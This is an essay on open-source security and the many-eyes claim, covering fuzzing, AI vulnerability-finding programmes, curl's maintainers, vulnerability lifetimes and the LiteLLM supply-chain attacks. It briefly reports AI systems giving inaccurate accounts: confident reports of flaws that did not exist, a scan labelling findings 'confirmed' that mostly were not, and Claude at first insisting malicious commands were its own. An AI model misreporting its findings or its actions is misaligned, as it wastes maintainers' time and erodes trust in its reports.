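In 2015 Hanno Böck combined afl with AddressSanitizer, a memory checker that turns errors like Heartbleed into crashes. At the time afl could only supply input as files, so Böck wrote a wrapper that passed a file's contents to OpenSSL as if they had arrived over a network. The combination found Heartbleed in six hours.

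Zalewski was cautious about the success of his own tool, afl. In a message that Wheeler (2015) quotes in *Re*, he argued that people who test a tool on a bug they already know about can hardly avoid adjusting the test to suit the bug. He asked whether anybody would have thought of running afl in this way, on this code, before the disclosure. Zalewski (2015), in *Re*, added that he would not accept such a result from a proprietary tool without scrutiny, so he would not accept it from afl either. Wheeler replied that wrapping a network program is a general technique that others can copy. By contrast, Coverity's rule about byte-swapped data finds only Heartbleed and a few very similar flaws.

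In 2014, Codenomicon used a different method to detect bugs. Its engineers had built the TLS rules into their fuzzer, and a new extension, Safeguard, checked whether a server's answers met expectations. This method requires someone to write those expectations first.

Fuzzers also needed a dedicated check to detect Log4Shell, because the attack causes neither a crash nor a memory error. In December 2021, Google gave the company Code Intelligence $25,000 for extending Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java, to detect remote JNDI lookups (Google, 2021). The two companies also set up continuous fuzzing of Log4j in OSS-Fuzz.

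The slides for the talk *Fuzzing Java with Jazzer* (2022) demonstrate Jazzer sending generated text to Log4j's error-logging command. The last progress line before Jazzer reported the flaw shows 9,801 inputs, or about four seconds' work. According to the slides, the demonstration benefited from hindsight. Jazzer needed a second improvement, to how it tracks lookups in Java's tables of names and values, and it finds the flaw only when someone fuzzes Log4j itself. Fuzzing Courtbook would probably have missed the flaw, presumably because the fuzzer would have had to get through much more code first.

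Anyone who knew in 2020 that a JNDI lookup should be flagged already knew most of what they needed to find Log4Shell by reading the code. The new detector is still useful because it applies that knowledge to every Java project fuzzed with Jazzer. Toffalini, Holz and colleagues (2026) note in *Jazzer* that fuzzing research has paid limited attention to languages like Java, which prevent most memory errors but not logic errors.

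### OSS-Fuzz and the code it never reached

Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017), in *OSS-Fuzz*, reported that after five months the service was running 10 trillion inputs a day. It has grown a great deal since, according to Google's 2021 figures and the summary in *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects*:

| Date | Projects | Vulnerabilities found so far |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | 264 possible ones |
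| December 2021 | over 500 | over 7,000 |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | over 13,000 |

By May 2025 OSS-Fuzz had also led to fixes for 50,000 bugs. But a fuzzer needs a fuzz target, a small program that passes its inputs to some part of the package, and it cannot test code that no target reaches. In 2024 Google used a language model to write new targets for projects already in OSS-Fuzz. SC Media reports that these targets covered more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects and revealed 26 flaws. Google said that nobody could have found these flaws without the new targets. Most were reads past the end of a memory block, as in Heartbleed, an error that fuzzers with a memory checker detect well. The flaws had survived because the existing targets never ran the faulty lines in a way that triggered the errors, so more years of fuzzing with those targets would not have found them.

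### Planted flaws and twenty real ones in OpenSSL

An AI system that reads code does not need an input that triggers the flaw, so it can examine parts of a package that fuzzers do not reach. Google's Big Sleep is an AI agent with tools that imitate a human security researcher's workflow. Its developers announced their first discovery in November 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. They expected fuzzing to remain at least as effective as Big Sleep overall.

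In August 2025 Big Sleep's team reported a vulnerability in curl, a data-transfer package that runs on phones, cars and televisions, and curl's maintainers confirmed it. In *ignore the slop* (2026) and other posts on the same blog, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes how AI changed the project's work. The Big Sleep report was the first he had received in which AI seemed to have found a real security problem, though he could not tell how much of the work people had done.

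That month the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The competing systems had to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in real projects, including curl, OpenSSL and Wireshark. Rival teams could then attack each repair, and the team that made it lost points if an attack succeeded. One flaw planted in curl copied text of any length into a 64-byte buffer. In another task, the organisers put Log4Shell back into a Java program. The competition's archive calls that flaw easy to recognise because it is so famous and Jazzer already has a detector for it.

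Planted flaws make scoring easy because the organisers know the answers, but they don't reliably show what a system would find elsewhere. Seven teams published their systems afterwards. According to a March 2026 research abstract listed by Vulners, all seven remained largely unusable.

The security company AISLE produced stronger evidence. It began analysing OpenSSL with its own AI system in August 2025. Fort, in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, gives the results for three releases:

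| OpenSSL security release | Vulnerabilities fixed | Found by AISLE |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 4 | 3 |
| January 2026 | 12 | 12 |
| April 2026 | 7 | 5 |

OpenSSL's maintainers confirmed and published the vulnerabilities AISLE found, and they accepted AISLE's fixes for half of them. Some of the flaws dated back to 1998, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*. These had gone undetected through the clean-up after Heartbleed, the audit and the stricter reviews. Walden had counted only 22 OpenSSL vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2019.

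At least one of the January flaws was relatively recent. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* lists it as affecting only versions from 3.4 onwards, and credits both AISLE's researchers and someone at another company, Metadust, with finding it.

### Project Glasswing's 38,000 candidates

In February 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found over 500 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. In April it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

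Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. In wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, Mythos Preview found a flaw that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. Six outside security companies try to reproduce such findings, giving priority to the most severe, and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings directly, often because maintainers have asked for everything at once. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

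| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| reviewed by the outside companies | 6,376 |
| confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the 5,087 findings reported to them, and outside companies had yet to look at 83% of the candidates. The share of fixes is low partly because many reports are recent and because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers publish without announcing them. But in May Anthropic acknowledged that the low number also reflected a real problem, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Severe bugs were taking two weeks to fix on average.

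VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. Patrick Garrity counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, 15 more than in September. The ledger also had 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, which made him doubt Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the reviewed findings were real.

The duplicates are consistent with that figure because Anthropic counts a bug as real even if somebody else has already reported it or the maintainer decides not to fix it. The figure is less reliable for the unreviewed candidates, though, because the companies did not review a random sample.

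Garrity also traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence of exploitation for only two. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that fixes arrived in time, or that attackers have easier methods.

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Patch the Planet. Trail of Bits, a security company, lists 2,036 potential bugs reported in 70 codebases. Of these, 1,357 are confirmed, and the projects have merged 466 fixes. That is about one fix for every three confirmed bugs, a better rate than Glasswing's, though the two programmes count different things. *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, October 2026) describes another effort that concentrates on repairs.

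Even a finished fix may not reach users. In *Broccoli2shell*, Bar (2026) reports that two researchers at OpenAI's Codex Security found a serious flaw in Brotli, Google's compression library. Zorz (2026), in *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)*, writes that a fix had been in Brotli's public code since 27 February 2026, but the project issued no warning or new version until October. For those eight months, compared with nine days for Log4j, anyone could have worked out the flaw by studying the fix.

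Many projects had also copied Brotli's code into their own instead of listing it as a dependency, so each copy has to be fixed separately. OpenSourceMalware's *CVE-2026-111497 Brotli Bug Reaches Far Beyond Node.js* (2026) found copies in database engines, programs that draw fonts and "plenty of things nobody remembers adding". Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, disclosed the flaw on 21 October, and within a week a security company was recording attacks.

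### What curl's maintainers received

Early AI bug reports were mostly a nuisance to the people who had to check them. Curl paid rewards for vulnerabilities, and during 2025 it received a growing number of long, confidently worded reports about flaws that did not exist. According to LWN, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also tried banning reporters, who could open new accounts, and shaming them publicly, which helped somewhat.

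In January 2026, curl received seven reports within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none was a vulnerability, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Curl stopped offering bug bounties at the end of the month to remove the incentive for careless reports.

By spring, reports of invented flaws had almost stopped, and Stenberg had a different problem, which he calls "high quality chaos". More than one report arrived each day, four to five times the rate of 2024. About 15% to 16% described a confirmed vulnerability, about the same share as in the years before AI reports, and many others described ordinary bugs. The team therefore checks six or seven reports, each often hundreds of lines long, for every vulnerability it confirms.

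Stenberg normally works 50 hours a week on curl, but he was now working more than ever, and his wife had become worried. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had already confirmed 12 vulnerabilities, a record. Sorting out reports took most of Stenberg's time, although none of the vulnerabilities found in the last few years had been severe. The last one that curl rated high dated from October 2023. He would like more of the companies that use curl to pay for support so that the project could hire more developers, but he does not expect them to.

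Curl's experience with Mythos shows why a model's own confirmation of a vulnerability is not enough. A Mythos scan of curl's code in May 2026 reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described documented behaviour, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also described about 20 other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Curl was a difficult target by then because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes.

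In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the findings themselves. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic had too few people to check its own backlog. Stenberg said in November that curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that were public, VulnCheck counted 19 that curl had decided were not vulnerabilities, six it had confirmed as low-severity vulnerabilities and nine it had not yet decided on. Curl had confirmed about a quarter of the public reports it had assessed, far below the 94.2% in Anthropic's reviewed sample.

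Some maintainers have started taking breaks together. The OpenJS Foundation's security team stopped work from 17 September to 6 October 2026, following curl's example from the summer. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work for JavaScript packages. No emergency occurred during the break, but reports kept coming at nearly the usual rate. The team published 34 vulnerabilities in September, its highest monthly total so far, although it worked only about half the month.

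### Estimating what two searchers both missed

The number of flaws found does not tell a maintainer how many are left. One way to estimate this is capture–recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose two AI systems search squeeze separately. The first finds 40 flaws, the second finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second system found 20 of the first one's 40, so it seems to find about half of all flaws. If its 50 flaws are half, there are 100 in total. As a formula, with a and b for the two counts and m for the number in common:

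estimated total = a × b / m = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100

Together the two systems found 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 different flaws, which leaves about 30.

The method assumes that a flaw found by one system is no easier for the other to find than any other flaw. That is unlikely if developers trained both on similar public code and similar descriptions of past vulnerabilities. Suppose squeeze really has 200 flaws, and both systems find the same 50 of them easy:

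| | Flaws present | First system finds | Second system finds | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy flaws | 50 | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| hard flaws | 150 | 10 | 20 | 1.3 |
| all flaws | 200 | 40 | 50 | 19.3 |

The two lists look almost the same as before, so the estimate is again slightly over 100, but 200 flaws exist and about 130 remain instead of 30. Flaws that neither system can find, which are the share c in the model of independent readers, make the error worse because they never appear in the counts.

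The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one system searches the code that reads files and the other searches the code that handles network connections, because they will then have few findings in common. It also happens if maintainers fix the first system's findings before the second one starts.

Separate AI searches do find the same flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that two security companies, Calif and Wiz, independently found the same critical flaw in PHP, Calif by using GPT-5.6 Sol. VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Stenberg also receives very detailed reports of the same flaw from different people. A sound estimate of the overlap would require complete lists from separate searches of the same version, which these cases don't provide. But they give maintainers a reason to be suspicious when a second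 AI system finds little that is new.

### Whether finding flaws replaces understanding

There is a good case that maintainers can do without a deep understanding of their code if machines find its flaws. Codenomicon's fuzzer found Heartbleed without anyone asking what heartbeats were for, and the fix took only a few lines. AI tools can also check code against what people have written about it. One found a comment in curl that described an argument as optional, although the function would crash without it. Others look for mismatches between curl's code and the standards it is supposed to follow, and Heartbleed was a mismatch of that kind.

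AI bug-finding tools can examine versions of curl for systems where its maintainers have no other way to analyse the code. They can also read thousands of small packages that, realistically, no one would otherwise read.

The first argument against replacing human readers with these tools is that someone must still decide what to do about the tools' findings. Whether odd behaviour is a vulnerability depends on what a package promises its users, which is why curl's maintainers rejected three of Mythos's five claims. Stenberg finds AI tools bad at judging this, though he says the same of human reporters. The patches these tools propose often need more work. Log4j's maintainers kept the expansion of logged text as a feature after the 2014 complaint, and the same complaint from an AI tool might have changed nothing unless it also explained the danger of JNDI.

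Deleting code is sometimes the best repair, but a tool that only looks for errors may not suggest it. In September 2025 a researcher reported a flaw in curl's support for krb5-ftp, an old way of protecting file transfers. Attackers could not reach the flaw because the feature was already broken for other reasons. The maintainers could have patched the flaw, but they removed the whole feature, as OpenSSL had done with heartbeats in TLS.

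Stenberg also wants to know how curl works because it helps him make better decisions, find the causes of problems and keep the design sound. He considers human code review much better than AI review and says the tools have not replaced people, but an AI reviewer often finds another problem or two in a complicated change after the human reviewers can find nothing more wrong. People and machines seem to miss partly different flaws, so a project that gives up either will miss more. The results from OpenSSL leave little doubt that AI now finds flaws that years of human reading had missed, but there is much less evidence that it can take over the decisions.

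### Flaws across projects, and planted code

The combined flaws described earlier are harder to find, but there is some encouraging evidence that AI tools can help. Stenberg reports that ZeroPath, an AI code analyser, can read parts of the packages that curl depends on and find problems in how curl interacts with them. AI tools can also draw on information about many other packages to detect when curl relies on a wrong assumption about one of them. This would help with the 36 pairs in Courtbook, but it is less clear that it would uncover the password leak, which takes three pieces at once.

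The published totals don't show how many of the flaws depended on other packages. Anthropic's list names one project for each finding, but a flaw listed under one project can still involve others. The official record of Log4Shell, for example, names Log4j but omits the role of the programs that logged a visitor's name. Somebody would have to read the individual reports to count such flaws.

The AI Cyber Challenge offers limited evidence about finding planted code, because its organisers made little effort to hide the flaws they added. One of the flaws added to curl was in the code for an invented protocol called "totallyfineprotocl". Stenberg found the flaws he examined fairly straightforward and expected many current tools to catch them.

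The xz attacker worked much harder to avoid notice. An AI system that read only the public source would have missed the trigger, just as people did. It might have flagged the stray full stop in the build file, since these tools often report small inconsistencies. But such reports usually go to a project's maintainers, and the attacker, under the name Jia Tan, was one of xz's maintainers.

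## What the software cases show about the many-eyes claim

More readers, human or automated, would have helped with some of the failures described so far but not with others. The cases differ in which of the four conditions for the many-eyes claim failed:

| | Heartbleed | Log4Shell | xz utils | event-stream, chalk and debug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody reads the code | barely: one reviewer on record | yes | yes, the public source | few users read it before installing |
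| The reader can recognise the flaw | yes, but the reviewer missed it | only with knowledge of JNDI | not from the public source | often, by inspecting the npm files |
| The code they read is the code that runs | yes | yes | no | no, npm's copy differed from GitHub's |
| Reviewing the parts covers how they interact | yes, the flaw was in one function | no | no, other packages linked it to SSH | mostly, the harmful code was in single packages |
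| Main failure | too few readers | an unexamined interaction | a difference between source and release | trust in a name |

The last row involves some judgement. The change that introduced Heartbleed had a competent reviewer, but OpenSSL made it hard for anyone else to join in. Walden notes that before Heartbleed the project had no guidelines for outside contributors, received little work from them and had code that was difficult to understand. In the npm cases, as with xz, the published files differed from the public source. Most users didn't compare the two. They relied on the package's name and record, but whoever controls the publishing account decides what is released under that name.

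A remedy for one of these failures may not prevent another. A second careful reviewer might well have caught Heartbleed, but more readers of xz's public source would not have found its trigger. Comparing Log4j's releases with its source would not have exposed Log4Shell, because the flaw was in both.

### What famous failures leave out

These incidents are a biased sample, because they became famous when review failed. Suppose reviewers catch 950 of every 1,000 flaws before release, and the worst of the other 50 make the news. Someone who studies only the famous flaws will find that review missed all of them, and would find the same if reviewers had caught only 50 of every 1,000.

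Successful reviews attract much less attention. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* describes one in which someone replied to the author's posted patch and pointed out several bugs before the author had chosen a test strategy. The author doubts that readers without experience of distributed file systems would have found them all.

To learn how well scrutiny works, researchers need to include projects and files where nothing went wrong. *The Corrective Commit Probability Code Quality Metric* (2020) measures the share of a project's changes that fix bugs. This share was higher in the top 5% of projects by GitHub stars than in less popular projects from the same organisations. The paper attributes the difference to large communities finding bugs efficiently. That is plausible, since an organisation is unlikely to lower its standards for its best-known work, but popular projects may also change faster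 and so have more bugs to fix.

### Files that many developers had changed

A study of the Linux kernel seems to contradict the many-eyes claim. In *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009), Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a known vulnerability as other files.

Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, gives the details with updated data. It covers 10,454 files that 557 developers had changed over about 16 months. A file counted as vulnerable if somebody later fixed a vulnerability in it that had reached users, and 284 files did. Among files with at least nine developers, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the rest, but these files accounted for only 9.5% of the vulnerable files. A 2010 replication added the PHP language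 and Wireshark, a network traffic analyser. In all three projects, files with six or more developers were at least four times as likely to be vulnerable.

This is weak evidence against the many-eyes claim. The developers were changing the files, and every change could introduce a flaw. Vulnerable Linux files had 14.2 changes on average, compared with 4.0 for the others. Core kernel files tend to be complex and need frequent work. Security researchers also have good reason to search them first, and a file that nobody has examined counts as free of known vulnerabilities.

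Another study in RIT's list, from 2014, counted reviewers instead. It covered 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. However, a team may assign more reviewers to code it considers risky, much as sicker patients see more doctors. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of catching any given flaw:

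| | Simple file | Complex file |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws before review | 1 | 10 |
| Reviewers | 2 | 10 |
| Share of flaws that reviewers catch | 19% | 65% |
| Flaws left, on average | 0.8 | 3.5 |

The complex file has more reviewers and ends up with four times as many flaws, even though its reviewers did far more good. Adjusting for file size solves only part of this problem, because two files of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

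Who the developers were may matter more than how many there were. Chromium files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had helped review earlier security fixes. In Linux, files that linked otherwise separate groups of developers were more likely to be vulnerable. Meneely and Williams see this as support for Raymond's claim, since the groups were not benefiting from each other's views. The Linux result also suggests that flaws can be concentrated where two teams' work meets, even within one project.

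### Four years in the code

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied 5,914 catalogued vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. They measured each lifetime from the first change that contributed to the flaw to the last change that fixed it. Because tracing the first change by hand is slow, they usually estimated its date from the project's history. When they tested this method on 1,171 vulnerabilities with known origins, single estimates could be wrong by years, but the errors mostly cancelled out, and the average estimated lifetime was only 117 days too long.

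The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or just over four years. It was 758 days in Chromium, 1,733 in Linux and 2,602 in OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential curve, on which the share of flaws still present after t days is

e^(−t/1501)

On this curve, about 22% of the remaining flaws are fixed each year, and old flaws are no more likely to be fixed than new ones. Heartbleed lasted 828 days from the change that introduced it to the fix. About 58% of flaws on the curve last longer than that, or 73% if the curve uses OpenSSL's own average lifetime. Log4Shell lasted about 3,067 days, and only 13% of flaws on the curve last longer. However, the study covered C and C++ code, and Log4j is written in Java.

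Raymond's formal version of the many-eyes claim is that people will characterise almost every problem quickly. This looks false for vulnerabilities, even in large and famous projects, and counting undiscovered flaws would probably make the measured vulnerability lifetimes even longer.

The average lifetime also rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think developers are probably adding flaws at least as fast as they fix them. The rise could also mean that developers are clearing a backlog of old flaws while adding fewer new ones, but that should have changed the shape of the curve, and it did not. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues found that the operating system OpenBSD became less vulnerable between 1998 and 2020, as did Firefox between 2011 and 2020, though newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. The two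 studies are compatible, since Firefox was one of the projects in which Alexopoulos and colleagues found no rise in lifetimes.

The increase is steeper in package registries. Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025), in *Open Source, Open Threats?*, analysed 31,267 vulnerability reports on 14,675 packages. The average time between the first vulnerable version and the first fixed one grew from 1,056 to 1,956 days, and having more contributors did not seem to shorten it. Part of this growth is probably due to the packages in these registries getting older, since a package cannot contain a flaw older than itself.

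### Open and closed software

Closed software may do no better than open software. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) compared eight open and nine closed programs, including rivals such as Firefox and Internet Explorer, using vulnerabilities published by January 2009. The typical severity was 5.7 out of 10 for open programs and 6.8 for closed ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The median share of unpatched vulnerabilities was 17.6% for open programs and 30.4% for closed ones, but the share varied widely even within one company. Microsoft had left 66% of the published vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer 7 unpatched, but only 4% of those in Office 2003.

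Schryen concludes that a vendor's policy matters more than whether its code is open. The comparison covered only 17 programs, though, so only a large difference would have stood out, and it did not adjust for a program's size or market share. Closed software can also have many testers. According to Microsoft, more than a million people tried a major update to Windows XP before its release.

The SolarWinds attack was a closed-source failure much like the one in xz. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies use to monitor their networks. Attackers broke into SolarWinds and swapped in altered source code while Orion was being built. SolarWinds signed the resulting updates, and thousands of customers installed them in 2020. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor that December while investigating a break-in at its own company. As with xz, the code that ran was not the code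 that developers had reviewed. SolarWinds had a paid staff, which xz lacked, so paying developers is not enough to prevent this mismatch. But Orion's customers had no source code to compare with the product, whereas Freund could trace the xz backdoor to a particular file within a day or so.

### Why nobody reviews the whole

In 2018, installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 others. The number of pairs among 79 packages is

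79 × 78 / 2 = 3,081

At an hour each, checking every pair would take one person about a year and a half, and checking the 79,079 possible groups of three would take almost 40 years. Starting with direct dependencies would save time but could still miss a flaw like Courtbook's password leak.

Even a finished review would cover only one assembly. If just two versions of each package were in use, there would be 2^79 possible combinations, or about 6 × 10^23. Few of them occur, and many differ in ways that do not affect security. Somebody still has to work out which differences matter, and another company with a slightly different list of packages has to repeat that work.

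No project has the job of reviewing the finished program as a whole. Maintainers and distributions each check something narrower. The company that ships the program is responsible for all of it, but did not write most of it and may not know what it contains.

Reviewers can also see too little at once within a single package. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* examined 3,663 known vulnerabilities and found that creating one took, on average, at least four separate changes. A reviewer who reads changes one at a time could reasonably approve each of them.

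### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained such failures in general terms in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which draws on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. The parts of these systems interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. The parts are also tightly coupled, meaning one event leads to the next before anybody can step in.

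Log4Shell fits the first half of this description well, since it came from features that worked as documented. Automatic updates on npm are a form of tight coupling, and waiting a week before installing a new version loosens it. Heartbleed does not fit, because a single part failed. The xz backdoor does not fit either, because Perrow's theory concerns accidents and the attackers deliberately built a harmful interaction.

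The main objection comes from researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These systems are complex and tightly coupled, yet have operated for long periods with few serious accidents. The researchers credit constant training, backup and a culture in which junior staff can halt an operation. Their work is a good reason to doubt that accidents are inevitable. It is less reassuring about assembled software, because no one is in charge of all eight of Courtbook's packages the way a captain is in charge of an aircraft carrier.

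Other critics point out that nobody has a reliable way to measure complexity and coupling in advance, so the theory can be made to fit almost any accident afterwards. Anyone who bases a prediction on it needs to specify what would prove the prediction wrong.

### Five predictions for composed AI systems

A composed AI system is an application built by joining models, software packages, data sources and tools from different makers. If such systems fail as assembled software does, the following should hold:

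1. People will examine famous components more closely than the ones most systems depend on. In the bug bounty data of Maillart and colleagues, better-known organisations received more reports. Interest also faded quickly, and by the trend they found, a programme gets about a quarter as many reports in its 32nd week as in its first. The prediction fails if the number of systems that rely on a component is a better guide to how many outsiders examine it than its fame is.

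2. Serious failures will mostly arise where components meet, or where the version people checked differs from the one that runs. Investigators would have to sort incidents by cause, since vulnerability databases usually name only one package. If most turn out to be like Heartbleed, an ordinary mistake inside one readable component, the prediction is wrong.

3. Inventories of components will help mainly after somebody has announced a flaw. Organisations with good inventories should find their affected systems sooner than others, but should not discover many more unknown flaws.

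4. Automated search will move the bottleneck from finding flaws to repairing them. Repair was often slow before AI tools became common. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study of 3,094 vulnerabilities in which 26.4% still had no patch 30 days after disclosure. Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Life of CVEs*, examined 62,800 pairings of a project with a vulnerability and found a median repair time of 34 days, leaving out repairs that took more than a year. Projects with over 1,000 authors took 68 days, compared with 24 to 28 for smaller ones, so extra people do not guarantee faster repairs. The prediction fails if reports keep rising and the backlog of confirmed flaws does not, perhaps because AI tools also write fixes that maintainers can accept quickly.

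5. Attackers will favour components that many people trust and few people maintain. Simply counting malicious packages would be a poor test. Akhavani and colleagues found that 49% of npm's vulnerability reports concerned deliberately malicious packages, but anyone can upload one without first winning users' trust. It would be better to compare the established components that attackers take over with others that have equally many users. If both groups have about the same number of maintainers, thin staffing is not what attracts attackers.

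## LiteLLM, a software package that AI applications share

LiteLLM is a free Python package that lets a program use AI models from many companies. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of it on PyPI, the Python registry. Because many AI applications share the package, the two attacks are an early test of the predictions for composed AI systems.

### One interface and many keys

Suppose the tennis club wants Courtbook to answer members' questions. The developer plans to send easy questions to one company's cheap model and hard ones to another company's better model. Each company expects requests in its own format and bills the owner of the access key sent with each request. With LiteLLM, the developer writes every request in OpenAI's format, and LiteLLM translates it for any of more than 100 models. To switch companies, the developer changes the model's name and supplies another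 key.

LiteLLM can also run as a gateway, a server that all of an organisation's applications share. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean account of the October attack, explains that the gateway keeps the model companies' keys in a database. The applications then no longer need those keys, and an administrator can replace a leaked key in one place. But someone who breaks into the gateway gets every key, which is why Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* calls such services high-value targets.

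LiteLLM had 97.0 million downloads from PyPI in the 30 days to mid-November 2026, according to pepy.tech's *litellm*. The count includes automated builds, which may fetch the same package many times a day, so the number of users is far smaller. *Three's a Crowd*, by the security company Wiz, reports that 36% of the cloud environments in the company's data contained LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 PyPI packages that directly depended on LiteLLM in March 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *litellm* listed 116 in mid-2024, though the two sources may count differently.

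These users run many different versions. The most downloaded version accounted for only 4.1% of downloads in the latest quarter, so even a thorough review of one release would cover little of what they run.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attack began with Trivy, a free scanner that many projects run automatically to look for security problems. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links it to a series of attacks by a group called TeamPCP:

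| March 2026 | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Trivy | attackers took over the scanner |
| 20–23 | npm packages | a worm spread through the registry |
| 23 | KICS, a security scanner from Checkmarx | attackers published malicious updates |
| 24 | LiteLLM | attackers published two malicious versions |
| 27 | Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services | attackers published two malicious versions |

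Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, explain that the attackers got into Trivy by abusing an automated process on GitHub, which used a setting that can give a stranger's proposed change access to the project's secrets. Stolen credentials then seem to have given access to one project after another. According to Akamai, the KICS and Telnyx updates were apparently made by people using credentials from earlier attacks.

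LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its own security checks. In LiteLLM's *Security Update*, the team says it believes the compromise came from Trivy. The attackers obtained a token for publishing on PyPI and uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly, 13 minutes apart. Neither had a matching release on GitHub. A scanner only needs to read code, so keeping the publishing token out of Trivy's reach would probably have stopped the attack at this point.

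The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started, including during installation. Both versions collected cloud credentials, keys for logging in to other computers, settings files and cryptocurrency wallets.

Callum McMahon of the AI company FutureSearch noticed the attack because his laptop froze. Each copy of the malicious code started Python, which started another copy, until about 11,000 processes were running. McMahon asked the AI assistant Claude to investigate. According to FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, Claude at first insisted that the suspicious commands were its own. After more questions, it found the malicious package and reproduced the attack in an isolated environment. The runaway copying was a mistake by the attackers that, as with xz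 utils, gave a user a symptom to trace. Without it, the theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Raymond's argument also depends on people being able to discuss the problems they notice, but bot accounts flooded the public GitHub discussion of the attack. FutureSearch cites an analysis that found 76% of these accounts were among those that had earlier drowned out warnings about Trivy.

Accounts conflict on how long the malicious versions stayed up. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch says 46 minutes, with 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes, with over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are more credible because it runs the registry and received the first report 79 minutes after the upload, which is already longer than the other two estimates.

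LiteLLM and an outside company, Veria Labs, checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of tampering. The damage from the malicious releases is harder to measure, but Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that they may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Removing a package from PyPI does not disable stolen keys, so their owners have to replace them, as website operators did after Heartbleed.

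### The key that nobody revoked

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the October attack to a separate leak on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a settings file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The team soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

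On 10 October, four and a half months later, an attacker used it to enter the agent system. The agents there needed an access token to propose changes to code on GitHub. Someone had given the system a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, with the owner's full powers. The attacker took this token and used it to steal two engineers' tokens.

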